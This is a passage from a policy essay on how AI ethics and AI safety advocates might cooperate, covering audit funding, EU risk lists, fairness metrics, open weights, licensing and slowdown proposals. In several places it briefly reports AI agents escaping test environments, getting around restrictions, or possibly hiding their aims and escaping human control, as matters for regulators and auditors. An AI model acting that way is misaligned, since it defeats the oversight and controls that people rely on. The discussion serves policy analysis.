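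### Provisions that compete

The two jobs compete when they draw on the same people or the same budget. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who signed the safe harbor letter, as saying that "the problem, as always, is money." Chen and colleagues report that testing a single AI agent on one hacking benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not including engineers' pay.

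A shared audit budget can run out quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state sets aside $6 million a year for audits, and Apollo's assessment of OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. At $400,000 per person-year, the assessment costs $800,000. Assessing six frontier developers this way costs $4.8 million, which leaves $1.2 million for everyone else. That pays for 40 audits of hiring or benefits software across the whole state, at $30,000 each. An official focused on the worst possible outcome will think this split is obviously right, but a legal aid lawyer will object strongly to it.

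The dispute over money is easier to settle if each kind of audit has its own fund. Frontier developers can easily afford $800,000, so a fee on them can pay for the deep assessments, leaving public money for audits of the systems that employers and agencies use. The near-term side should insist on this split before it endorses any general "audit fund".

Competition for people is harder to avoid, although it is limited to some kinds of audit. A careful statistician with honest data can calculate the impact ratios in a New York audit, so that work doesn't take specialists away from frontier laboratories. But suppose a benefits office starts using an AI agent that reads files, writes to claimants and decides whom to investigate. Its auditors will have to go through long records of what the agent did and work out why, which METR and Redwood struggled to do at OpenAI. Few people can do this, and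 the frontier companies' December deadline will make them more expensive to hire.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields design some evaluations jointly. Agents in public services would be a good place to start. Auditors could use the same logs to check whether an agent got around a restriction and whether it investigated some groups of claimants more than others. One team could do both checks for less money than two teams, if it included someone who knows how the benefits office works and could interview claimants. The two audits could share much less if nobody outside the company has used the model yet, so in that case a law would do better to name them separately and give each its own criteria and deadline.

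## Choosing which risks a standard covers

Audit criteria usually come from a standard, so whoever decides which risks the standard lists and how to measure them also decides much of what auditors look for.

### How a standard gains force

A standards body sets up a committee, and the body's national members send experts, many of whom work for companies that can afford to pay for their time. The committee writes a draft, publishes it for comment, revises it and puts it to a vote. It aims for consensus, which standards bodies define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points. That definition favours people who can keep attending, because a small charity that objects strongly at the first meeting has to keep objecting for three years for its opposition to count as sustained.

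A standard is voluntary until someone gives it force, as when a hospital writes it into a contract with a software supplier or a legislature refers to it in a law. The European Union's AI Act is such a law, and CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes it as product safety legislation that relies heavily on "harmonised" standards, which the European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method works, so most companies will follow the standard.

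### Four drafts of one list

No harmonised standards existed for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, when the Act's rules for them began to apply in August 2025. The Act allowed companies to sign a code of practice instead. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and almost 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts but didn't vote on them. The chairs for safety and security included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe from AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for criticising the power of technology companies.

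The strictest part of the code covers models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The experts had to decide which risks fit, and their answer changed:

| Version | Main list of risks | Place of discrimination |
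|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft | The same, with automated research moved under loss of human oversight | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | On a list of optional risks |
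| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that companies have to consider |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the original six risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted the entry on discrimination to be broader. Commenting on the first draft, CDT (2024) objected that the entry covered only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination, so a company might neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom anti-discrimination law is mainly meant to protect. CDT also thought it unclear how that law applied to these models.

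The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept both words. It also explained how the experts had chosen the main risks. Among other things, they asked whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. Discrimination was still on the list, so the experts evidently thought developers could assess it.

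They said they removed it in the third draft because other laws dealt with it better, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems and the EU's data protection law. They also read the words "specific to" strictly, so that a risk counts only if it comes from the abilities that set the most advanced models apart. Discrimination fails that test because older, weaker models discriminate too.

This is a reasonable division of labour in principle, since a model's developer doesn't know who will use it to screen job applicants, but the employer does. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) shows how the two sets of rules could leave a risk unmanaged. Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on top of a large model that favours some groups. The Act requires the software company to manage only the risks it can reduce through the tool's design or by giving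 users technical information, and the company can't retrain the model. The draft required the model's developer to document its checks for bias, but not to share that documentation with the software company. Both companies could follow the rules while the tool kept rejecting people unfairly.

CDT also disputed the strict reading, citing research that found larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they get better at understanding the dialect. This finding is enough to rebut the idea that discrimination can never be specific to advanced models, but it concerns only one dialect and doesn't show that discrimination generally grows with capability.

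Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, blamed corporate pressure for the change to the list. Two of them belonged to the group commenting on the drafts, and Laura Caroli had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary staffer. They argued that a model can endanger rights just because many people use it. Their evidence of corporate pressure is weaker than this argument. They report that a workshop participant spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI, which is consistent with corporate pressure but doesn't show who changed the list or why.

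### What the final text requires

The final code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, no longer calls any risk optional. It has a list of four "specified" risks and a separate set of twelve or so examples that companies have to draw on when they look for others. The examples include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, democratic processes, the environment and concentration of power. A company has different duties for each:

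| | The four specified risks | Discrimination and the other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a systemic risk? | Always | Only if the company finds that it meets the definition |
| How does the company set limits? | Measurable tiers, based on what the model can do | The same tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
| What does it tell the regulator? | Its estimates, test results and safeguards | How it looked for such risks, with full results only if it found one |

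A company has to consider discrimination, but if it concludes that the risk isn't specific to its model's advanced capabilities, the code doesn't require it to set a limit or run a test for that risk. The company sends a description of its search for risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Confidentiality rules apply, so a job applicant may never learn that the company considered discrimination.

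The text is still better for people with the near-term outlook than the third draft was. If a company finds that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must decide what level is acceptable and hold back the model if the risk exceeds it. The entry on manipulation also mentions exploiting people because of protected characteristics, such as race or sex.

Developers disagreed about whether to sign the code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and not those on transparency and copyright. It could do this because the code puts the two outlooks' main concerns in separate chapters.

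The list has also spread beyond Europe. CSET suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape what people everywhere expect of frontier developers. OpenAI's California framework covers the same four risks. California's law doesn't require that exact list, so OpenAI probably found it convenient to use one framework in both places. A group that loses an argument over a list in the EU may therefore find companies using the same list in California.

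### What the Commission has enforced

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. When it announced this, it described their duties more broadly than the code does, adding threats to fundamental rights to the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

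The AI Office's first questions, sent on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, were narrower. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One was about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, which were also asked how they comply with copyright law. Artists and publishers have wanted this information for years, so the requests partly served the near-term side. But neither set seems to have included questions specifically about discrimination.

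On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. The Act has already achieved more than California's law, which didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow.

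It is early to judge the Commission on three months of questions, and it was bound to start with incidents that had made headlines. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three AI policy groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, which is a problem for every risk on the list. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Checking matters even more for discrimination, because there the company also declares whether the duties apply.

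Leaving a risk off the main list can also turn out well for the people affected by that risk. The code mentions sexual images made without consent only among its examples. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that generate them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A ban is much stronger than a duty to assess a risk, so the experts were right that another law could sometimes do more. Relying on other laws has worked less well for discrimination, because the EU has postponed the rules the experts were counting on.

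### When an institution drops part of the list

A government can also narrow a list after everyone has agreed on it, as Britain and the United States both did in 2025.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and its early plans covered weapons, loss of control and effects on society, including bias. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect the public and help the economy grow. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute was still testing frontier models, including for signs that they might escape human control.

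There is a decent case for the institute's decision to set bias aside. A small team with security clearances can't do everything, and Britain has separate regulators for equality and data protection. But the institute can often test a model before release, which those regulators can't necessarily do. People concerned with near-term harms therefore lost the help of the government body with the best access to the systems.

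The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was to work with companies on voluntary standards and examine demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control wasn't among the examples, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude it, so people with the long-term outlook also have reason to worry about this kind of change.

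A month later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that many companies use to organise their work on AI risks. The framework's first version lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including fairness "with harmful bias managed". The White House wanted references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" removed. Its stated aims were to protect free speech and make sure that the AI the government buys reflects truth and not "social engineering agendas".

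Supporters of this can argue that a technical agency shouldn't use a risk guide to steer companies on contested political questions, and that a guide that does so won't survive a change of government. But deciding that misinformation isn't a risk worth mentioning is also political. The instruction came from the White House, and NIST's technical staff and the companies using the guide hadn't agreed that the topics were unimportant.

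If a law refers to a voluntary guide, deleting a few words from the guide can have legal effects. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law has a better defence if it found the problem through an internal review and substantially follows the most recent version of NIST's companion guide on generative AI, or another recognised framework. If NIST drops a topic from that guide, the defence changes without a vote in Texas. A legislature can avoid this by citing a dated version and reviewing later versions before adopting them.

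In both countries, elected governments with other priorities narrowed the work of a shared institution. AI safety researchers did not push AI ethics out. Rawls's test considers what each partner would do if it became dominant, but a coalition that depends on a public body also has to consider what a government indifferent to both partners would do. Such a government would probably keep the parts of the work that sound like national security. A partner concerned with long-term risks who benefits from that can show good faith by objecting when the other half of the work disappears.

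### Should engineers define rights?

The AI Act's rules on discrimination mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and migration. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026, but the missing standards helped make that date unrealistic, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

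Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the reference to the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286:2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to organise and check its own work. This was probably one of the easier subjects to agree on, because a company can have excellent procedures whatever it counts as unfair.

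Choosing a measure of unfairness is harder, as an invented example shows. A benefits office uses software to decide whose claims to investigate in two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 200 people have made incorrect claims, and in group B, 100 have. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the incorrect claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
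| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flagged people whose claims were correct | 33% | 53% |

A standard that requires equal error rates would pass this software, because a person with a correct claim has a 10% chance of being flagged in either group. A standard that requires the office to investigate both groups equally often would fail it, since group A faces more investigations. A third standard, which might require flags to be equally likely to be correct in both groups, would also fail it, because more than half of the flagged people in group B had made correct claims. When the groups differ in the share of claims that are incorrect, no imperfect tool that flags anyone correctly can equalise both the error rates and the likelihood that a flag is correct.

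An engineer can calculate all of these figures but has no special expertise in deciding which matters most. That depends on whether a needless investigation, unequal suspicion or an unreliable accusation is the worst wrong. Courts and legislatures normally decide such questions. Critics of the European system object that a committee dominated by companies will decide them instead, in a technical document, and that regulators will then presume that anyone who follows the document has respected people's rights.

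Outsiders also find the process hard to follow because standards bodies usually sell their standards and keep committee discussions private. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

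The defenders' best reply is that somebody has to turn "avoid discrimination" into something a company can test. If no committee does it, each company will choose its own measure and tend to choose one it passes. Judges can rule on a single case, but a company needs to know what to do before anyone sues. CDT points out that the law also has a safeguard, which lets the Commission write its own rules if it thinks a standard doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights.

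It would be better for the legislature or an equality regulator to choose which wrong to prevent, and for the committee to decide how to measure it. In the benefits example, the regulator could require that people with correct claims face the same chance of investigation in every group. The engineers would then settle the sample size, the margin of error and how often to repeat the test. The Commission is doing something similar with the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must make from December 2027. Uuk reports that the AI Office drafted the template with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and that anyone can comment on it until 15 January 2027.

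In November 2026 the forum that advises the Commission on the Act elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera, one of the critics who had protested against the third draft, as one of its two chairs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 that the near-term and long-term sides could help each other, chairs the Act's panel of scientific experts. Both bodies are only advisory, but they have begun to discuss working together.

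### Three ways to write the list

Drafters who can't agree on one list of risks can write two, much as California put training data and catastrophic risk in separate disclosure rules. This can go wrong, as it did in Europe, where X could sign one chapter and leave the others, and where the rules for frontier models started on time while those for hiring tools were delayed by 16 months. A coalition that chooses separate lists should make companies accept both, and should ask for an interim duty, such as publishing existing bias tests, if one list is delayed.

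A second option is to use the same process for every risk but different tests. Every company would identify its risks, measure them, set a limit, act when a system exceeds it and report the results. For weapons, the test might be whether novices get further with the model than without it. For discrimination, testers could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race and compare the scores. The final EU code comes close to this, but it requires tiers based on capabilities for the four main risks. Such tiers suit weapons much better than discrimination, which is a tendency rather than a skill. A common process should therefore let each risk have its own kind of measure, without treating risks that don't fit the main format as less important.

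The third option is to require companies to justify leaving a risk out. The EU code already makes companies describe how they looked for risks. It could also make them publish a reason for each of the twelve or so example risks that they decide not to treat as systemic. Outsiders could check a reason such as "We tested for discrimination against these groups and found gaps below this size." Even "Not specific to our model's capabilities" would at least give them a claim to challenge. This would deal with the weakness in New York's hiring law, which lets an employer stay silent if it decides the law doesn't apply.

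Legislators can put public institutions under the same duty. A law that sets up a testing institute could name the risks the institute must study and allow a minister to drop one only after publishing the reasons and waiting 60 days for objections. A determined government could still drop a risk, but both partners would have notice and could dispute the published reasons.

The duty to justify is probably the easiest of the three to negotiate, because each side only has to accept that the other's concern deserves an answer. But the duty is weak if nobody can reject a bad answer. It would be much more useful to whichever side lost the argument over the main list if a regulator could reject bad answers and order the missing test at the company's expense.

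## Recognising measures on which the reasons conflict

A testing standard can cover both discrimination and biological weapons, because a company that tests for one can also test for the other. Disclosure rules and audits mostly work this way too, since each side can add what it needs and accept the rest. But with some measures, the same fact that makes one side want a provision makes the other oppose it, and adding clauses doesn't help much.

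To identify these measures early, it helps to ask four questions: why each side wants the measure, how much of it they want, whom it should apply to, and how long it should last. Two sides that differ only on the first question can support the same measure. If they also differ on any of the other three, they want different rules, even if both call them "openness", "licensing" or a "slowdown".

### Open-weight models

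The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. Whether to release weights this way is probably the clearest of the three conflicts. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, papers also differed in how often they discussed openness, depending on how they dealt with the other field.

The best case for publishing weights is that it limits AI companies' power over the people who use their models. A hospital that relies on a hosted service such as ChatGPT depends on a company that can raise the price, monitor how staff use the service, hide its flaws or withdraw it. The company can do none of this to a copy on the hospital's own computers, and patients' records can stay in the building. Independent researchers can also examine the model without asking permission. Without published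 weights, countries with no frontier developer of their own would have to rent AI from a few American companies. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in September 2026 that a handful of entities must not control the frontier. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta were among the more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed a July letter promoting open weights.

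The strongest argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them after a serious misuse. The developer of a hosted model can block a user, watch for attacks and repair a safeguard that fails. Once people have the weights, they can remove the safeguards and keep the files forever.

British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for the strongest earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*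 reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with hacking. Clinics and small charities are typical weakly defended targets, so people with the near-term outlook have their own reason to worry about such attacks.

Both cases rest on the fact that nobody can take back a published model. The hospital can keep using it even if the company wants to withdraw it, and so can a criminal, whoever tries to stop them.

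Some people with the near-term outlook don't want open weights, either. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that open weights help companies embed AI throughout the economy while a few firms keep the most powerful systems and the infrastructure. A model's training data and development history can also remain opaque after its weights are published, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. An artist who wants to know whether a company used her work learns little from the weights. A coalition could therefore ask for documentation of training data. This would give her the information she needs, and the long-term side can accept it with a few exceptions for dangerous material.

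### Moonshot's middle course

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of a powerful model it was publishing, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated environments where the model practised tasks, but kept the model's general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

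Moonshot compared the new model with a similar version trained without these precautions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the new model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the other version scored 90.5%. The precautions therefore doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtering lowered the score by only about a tenth, and the new model still outperformed its predecessor.

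For someone worried about misuse, that is a small reduction. An attacker can try again after a failure, and anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material. Filtering probably did so little because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. It might work better for specialised knowledge that most users never need, such as how to grow a particular pathogen. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, because more organisations can check and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing hacking skills also weakens that benefit.

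A government could instead require developers to delay publishing weights, for example until closed models of similar ability have been on sale for a year. Defenders could use the closed models during that year to find and fix flaws, and the hospital would eventually get its own copy. A critic of concentrated power can object that, in such a fast field, the public would always have last year's model. Someone who expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 won't want anyone to publish the weights of such a model in 2028.

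Still, a delay is easier to correct than an immediate release, because a government can shorten it if the danger turns out to be small but can't withdraw files that people already have. In the meantime, a public body could run the newest models for universities and hospitals. That would help with price and access, though users would have to trust the public body with their records.

### Licences and size thresholds

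Under a licensing rule, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (Common Dreams, 2026) bases its argument for this on company law. The state limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation funds will deal with any harm the company does to others. This works tolerably well for accidents such as a chemical plant explosion. But no fund could compensate people for a global catastrophe, so the government has to check for the danger first and have the power to stop it.

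A similar argument applies to present harms, on a smaller scale. A family that loses its home because software wrongly stopped its benefits may win compensation three years later, but it will still have spent those years without the home. So both sides have a reason to want systems checked in advance, though they disagree about which systems.

The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, focuses on the largest companies. It would license the organisations that assess developers, not the developers themselves. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuse, explains that large developers would have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and get an independent audit every year. It says that only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10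 billion in spending on AI development over the past three years, would need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

People with the long-term outlook have good reason to start with the top tier. Deep assessments require scarce specialists, and a small company's scheduling software isn't going to escape human control. Their main objection should be that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with $4 billion in revenue could train the most capable model in the world and stay out of the top tier. Thresholds based on computing power have a related weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less of it.

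For someone concerned about present harms, any threshold based on size, such as the one in California's SB 53, doesn't address the problem. A cheap model can unfairly reject job applicants, and the harm is the same whoever built it. This person will want a low threshold or none.

But a low threshold also helps the largest companies. If complying with a licence costs $2 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with $10 million would spend 20% and might have to sell itself to the larger company. The conflict is partly within the near-term side, because someone with that outlook usually wants both to catch harmful small systems and to weaken the largest companies, and a low threshold serves the first aim at the expense of the second.

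A shortage of assessors could have the same effect as a high fee. In amuse's example, if only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, the shortage works like a ban. The Frontier Act's sponsors anticipated this and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the market for assessors every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself. That would avoid depending on private assessors, but a government agency can also have long delays.

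Two triggers would remove much of this conflict. A licence would apply to the few most capable models, whatever their developer earns. A second, much cheaper requirement would apply to anyone who uses AI to decide about jobs, housing, credit or benefits, whatever the size of the model. They would have to test the system for unfair treatment, tell people they use it and offer an appeal. A start-up that uses AI to translate menus would face neither requirement.

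The law would also have to say what happens when the licensing office misses its deadline. A small firm wants automatic approval, which would alarm anyone who fears catastrophe. One solution is to approve a late application automatically only if the model is less capable than one that already has a licence. A small firm could then catch up without waiting past the deadline, while a model more capable than every licensed one would always need a decision.

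### Five kinds of slowdown

Companies, campaigners and legislators now use similar language about slowing AI, but they propose quite different things.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement listed concerns including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and extinction. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The statement looked a lot like an incompletely theorized agreement.

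The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, so that society would have the option to "buy time". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory commented that a slowdown has to be international and that a bad one could make things worse. Another objected to a mindless race without any assurance that the technology will serve the public interest, a complaint also common among people concerned with near-term harms.

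In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave three reasons for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): the risks of losing control of AI, of its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of ability (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026).

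His follow-up on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises all five:

- Companies assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies, or outsiders they approve, test and audit models, and officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
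- Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
- A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Officials can extend the wait.
- Officials can block a model whose safety and security fall short of what its abilities require.

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to develop powerful AI, that AI's benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

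In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would measure AI mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would let companies pass the first limit only after showing that people can still monitor their models. They wrote that society has to decide how far AI should go.

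Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also immediately pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established safeguards, and individual developers who broke the ban could get 20 years in prison, according to Common Dreams.

| Proposal | What it would limit | What would end the limit |
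|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; it would create the means to slow down | Not stated |
| Amodei's plan | Unsafe models, and the use of new models to build better ones | For the wait, 60 to 90 days unless officials extend it |
| OpenAI's proposal | How far AI may exceed people | Each limit rises after developers show adequate safeguards |
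| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for now all advanced AI | For the pause, an agency's safeguards; for superintelligence, nothing |

### What would let a slowdown end

The last column matters most to a coalition, because the same discovery can end one partner's reason for slowing down and strengthen another's. Suppose that in 2028 researchers find a way to make AI reliably obey people, and nearly all experts accept it. Amodei would have what he wanted time to achieve, and Altman and Brockman could raise their limit. But an official from an office workers' union who joined the coalition because of job losses would have more reason to worry, since employers will replace people faster with an AI they trust.

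Conversely, if the government introduced generous income support and gave the public a share of AI companies' profits, the union official might be content to let development resume, but anyone who feared loss of control would be just as afraid. A coalition that asks only for "a slowdown" would therefore split as soon as either partner got what it wanted.

A third reason depends on China. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, so he combines it with export restrictions on advanced chips. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, instead proposes a freeze negotiated between the United States and China. Both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that AI couldn't escape human control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). If the American lead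 disappeared, Amodei's case for slowing at home would be weaker, while Rice's case for a joint freeze might be stronger.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi suggests a good way to separate such reasons. He wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everybody. Someone who says yes objects only to pausing alone and might support a treaty, while someone who says no has another objection, so a treaty won't win their support. An organiser could ask the union official a similar question, such as whether she would still want a slowdown if nobody lost their job.

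### How much is enough?

People who fear catastrophe disagree about how strong a slowdown has to be. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) collects several objections to Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody yet knows how to tell reliably whether a model will be dangerous, so approving models one by one could just legitimise risky ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the plan but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and mostly stopped the government from blocking dangerous models.

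Anthropic has started with less than Amodei recommends. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. So even a short delay can be useful, at least for computer security. Researchers are much less likely to be able to find out in 14 days whether a model is hiding its aims.

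Waiting is also expensive. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and it can't cancel about 80% of this. Spread evenly, the part it can't cancel is about $800 million a week. Anthropic could still use the computers during a wait to serve customers or study safety. But a company with bills this large has a strong reason to prefer a short wait and to oppose a halt, whatever its leaders believe.

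A ban also raises questions of degree. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". AI already does this in some areas and fails at simple errands in others, so courts could interpret the definition as covering either systems now on sale or almost nothing. A union might welcome the broad interpretation, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans might not. Legislators who support the ban for different reasons would have to choose between the two interpretations.

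### How near-term critics have answered

Some near-term critics reject the premise. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies. According to the institute's *Press* (2026) page, she told WIRED in November that people should distinguish real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to the established field of risk assessment. Engineers in that field assess systems such as aircraft and power stations by their actual failures and uses. A law based on this approach would require assessing what a specific system might do in a specific place, and wouldn't need to limit AI in general.

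Truthout objects to *Pacing the Frontier* because of who would be in charge. If the government slows AI on the advice of the few companies that build it, those companies become indispensable to defining the danger and writing the rules. Truthout asks who will own AI, how governments and employers will use it, and whether the public has a right to refuse it. These questions are compatible with slowing development. Someone who wants the public to be able to refuse AI could easily support a halt that companies didn't control.

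Competitors and former regulators worry that a freeze would protect whoever is ahead. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that when powerful companies lock up a market, smaller ones have to sell themselves or close. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere objected to a "privately coordinated slowdown" because it would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power and money. Cohere has an obvious interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal deal to slow down.

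Other critics have their own reasons to want less haste. Pielemeier notes that the signatories of *Centering Human Rights*, most of them from outside the rich countries, blame competition between companies and between states for the pace of AI. They think this pace worsens inequality and the gaps in regulators' capacity. They don't ask for a halt, but a regulator in a poor country would also gain from extra time if someone paid for the staff to use it.

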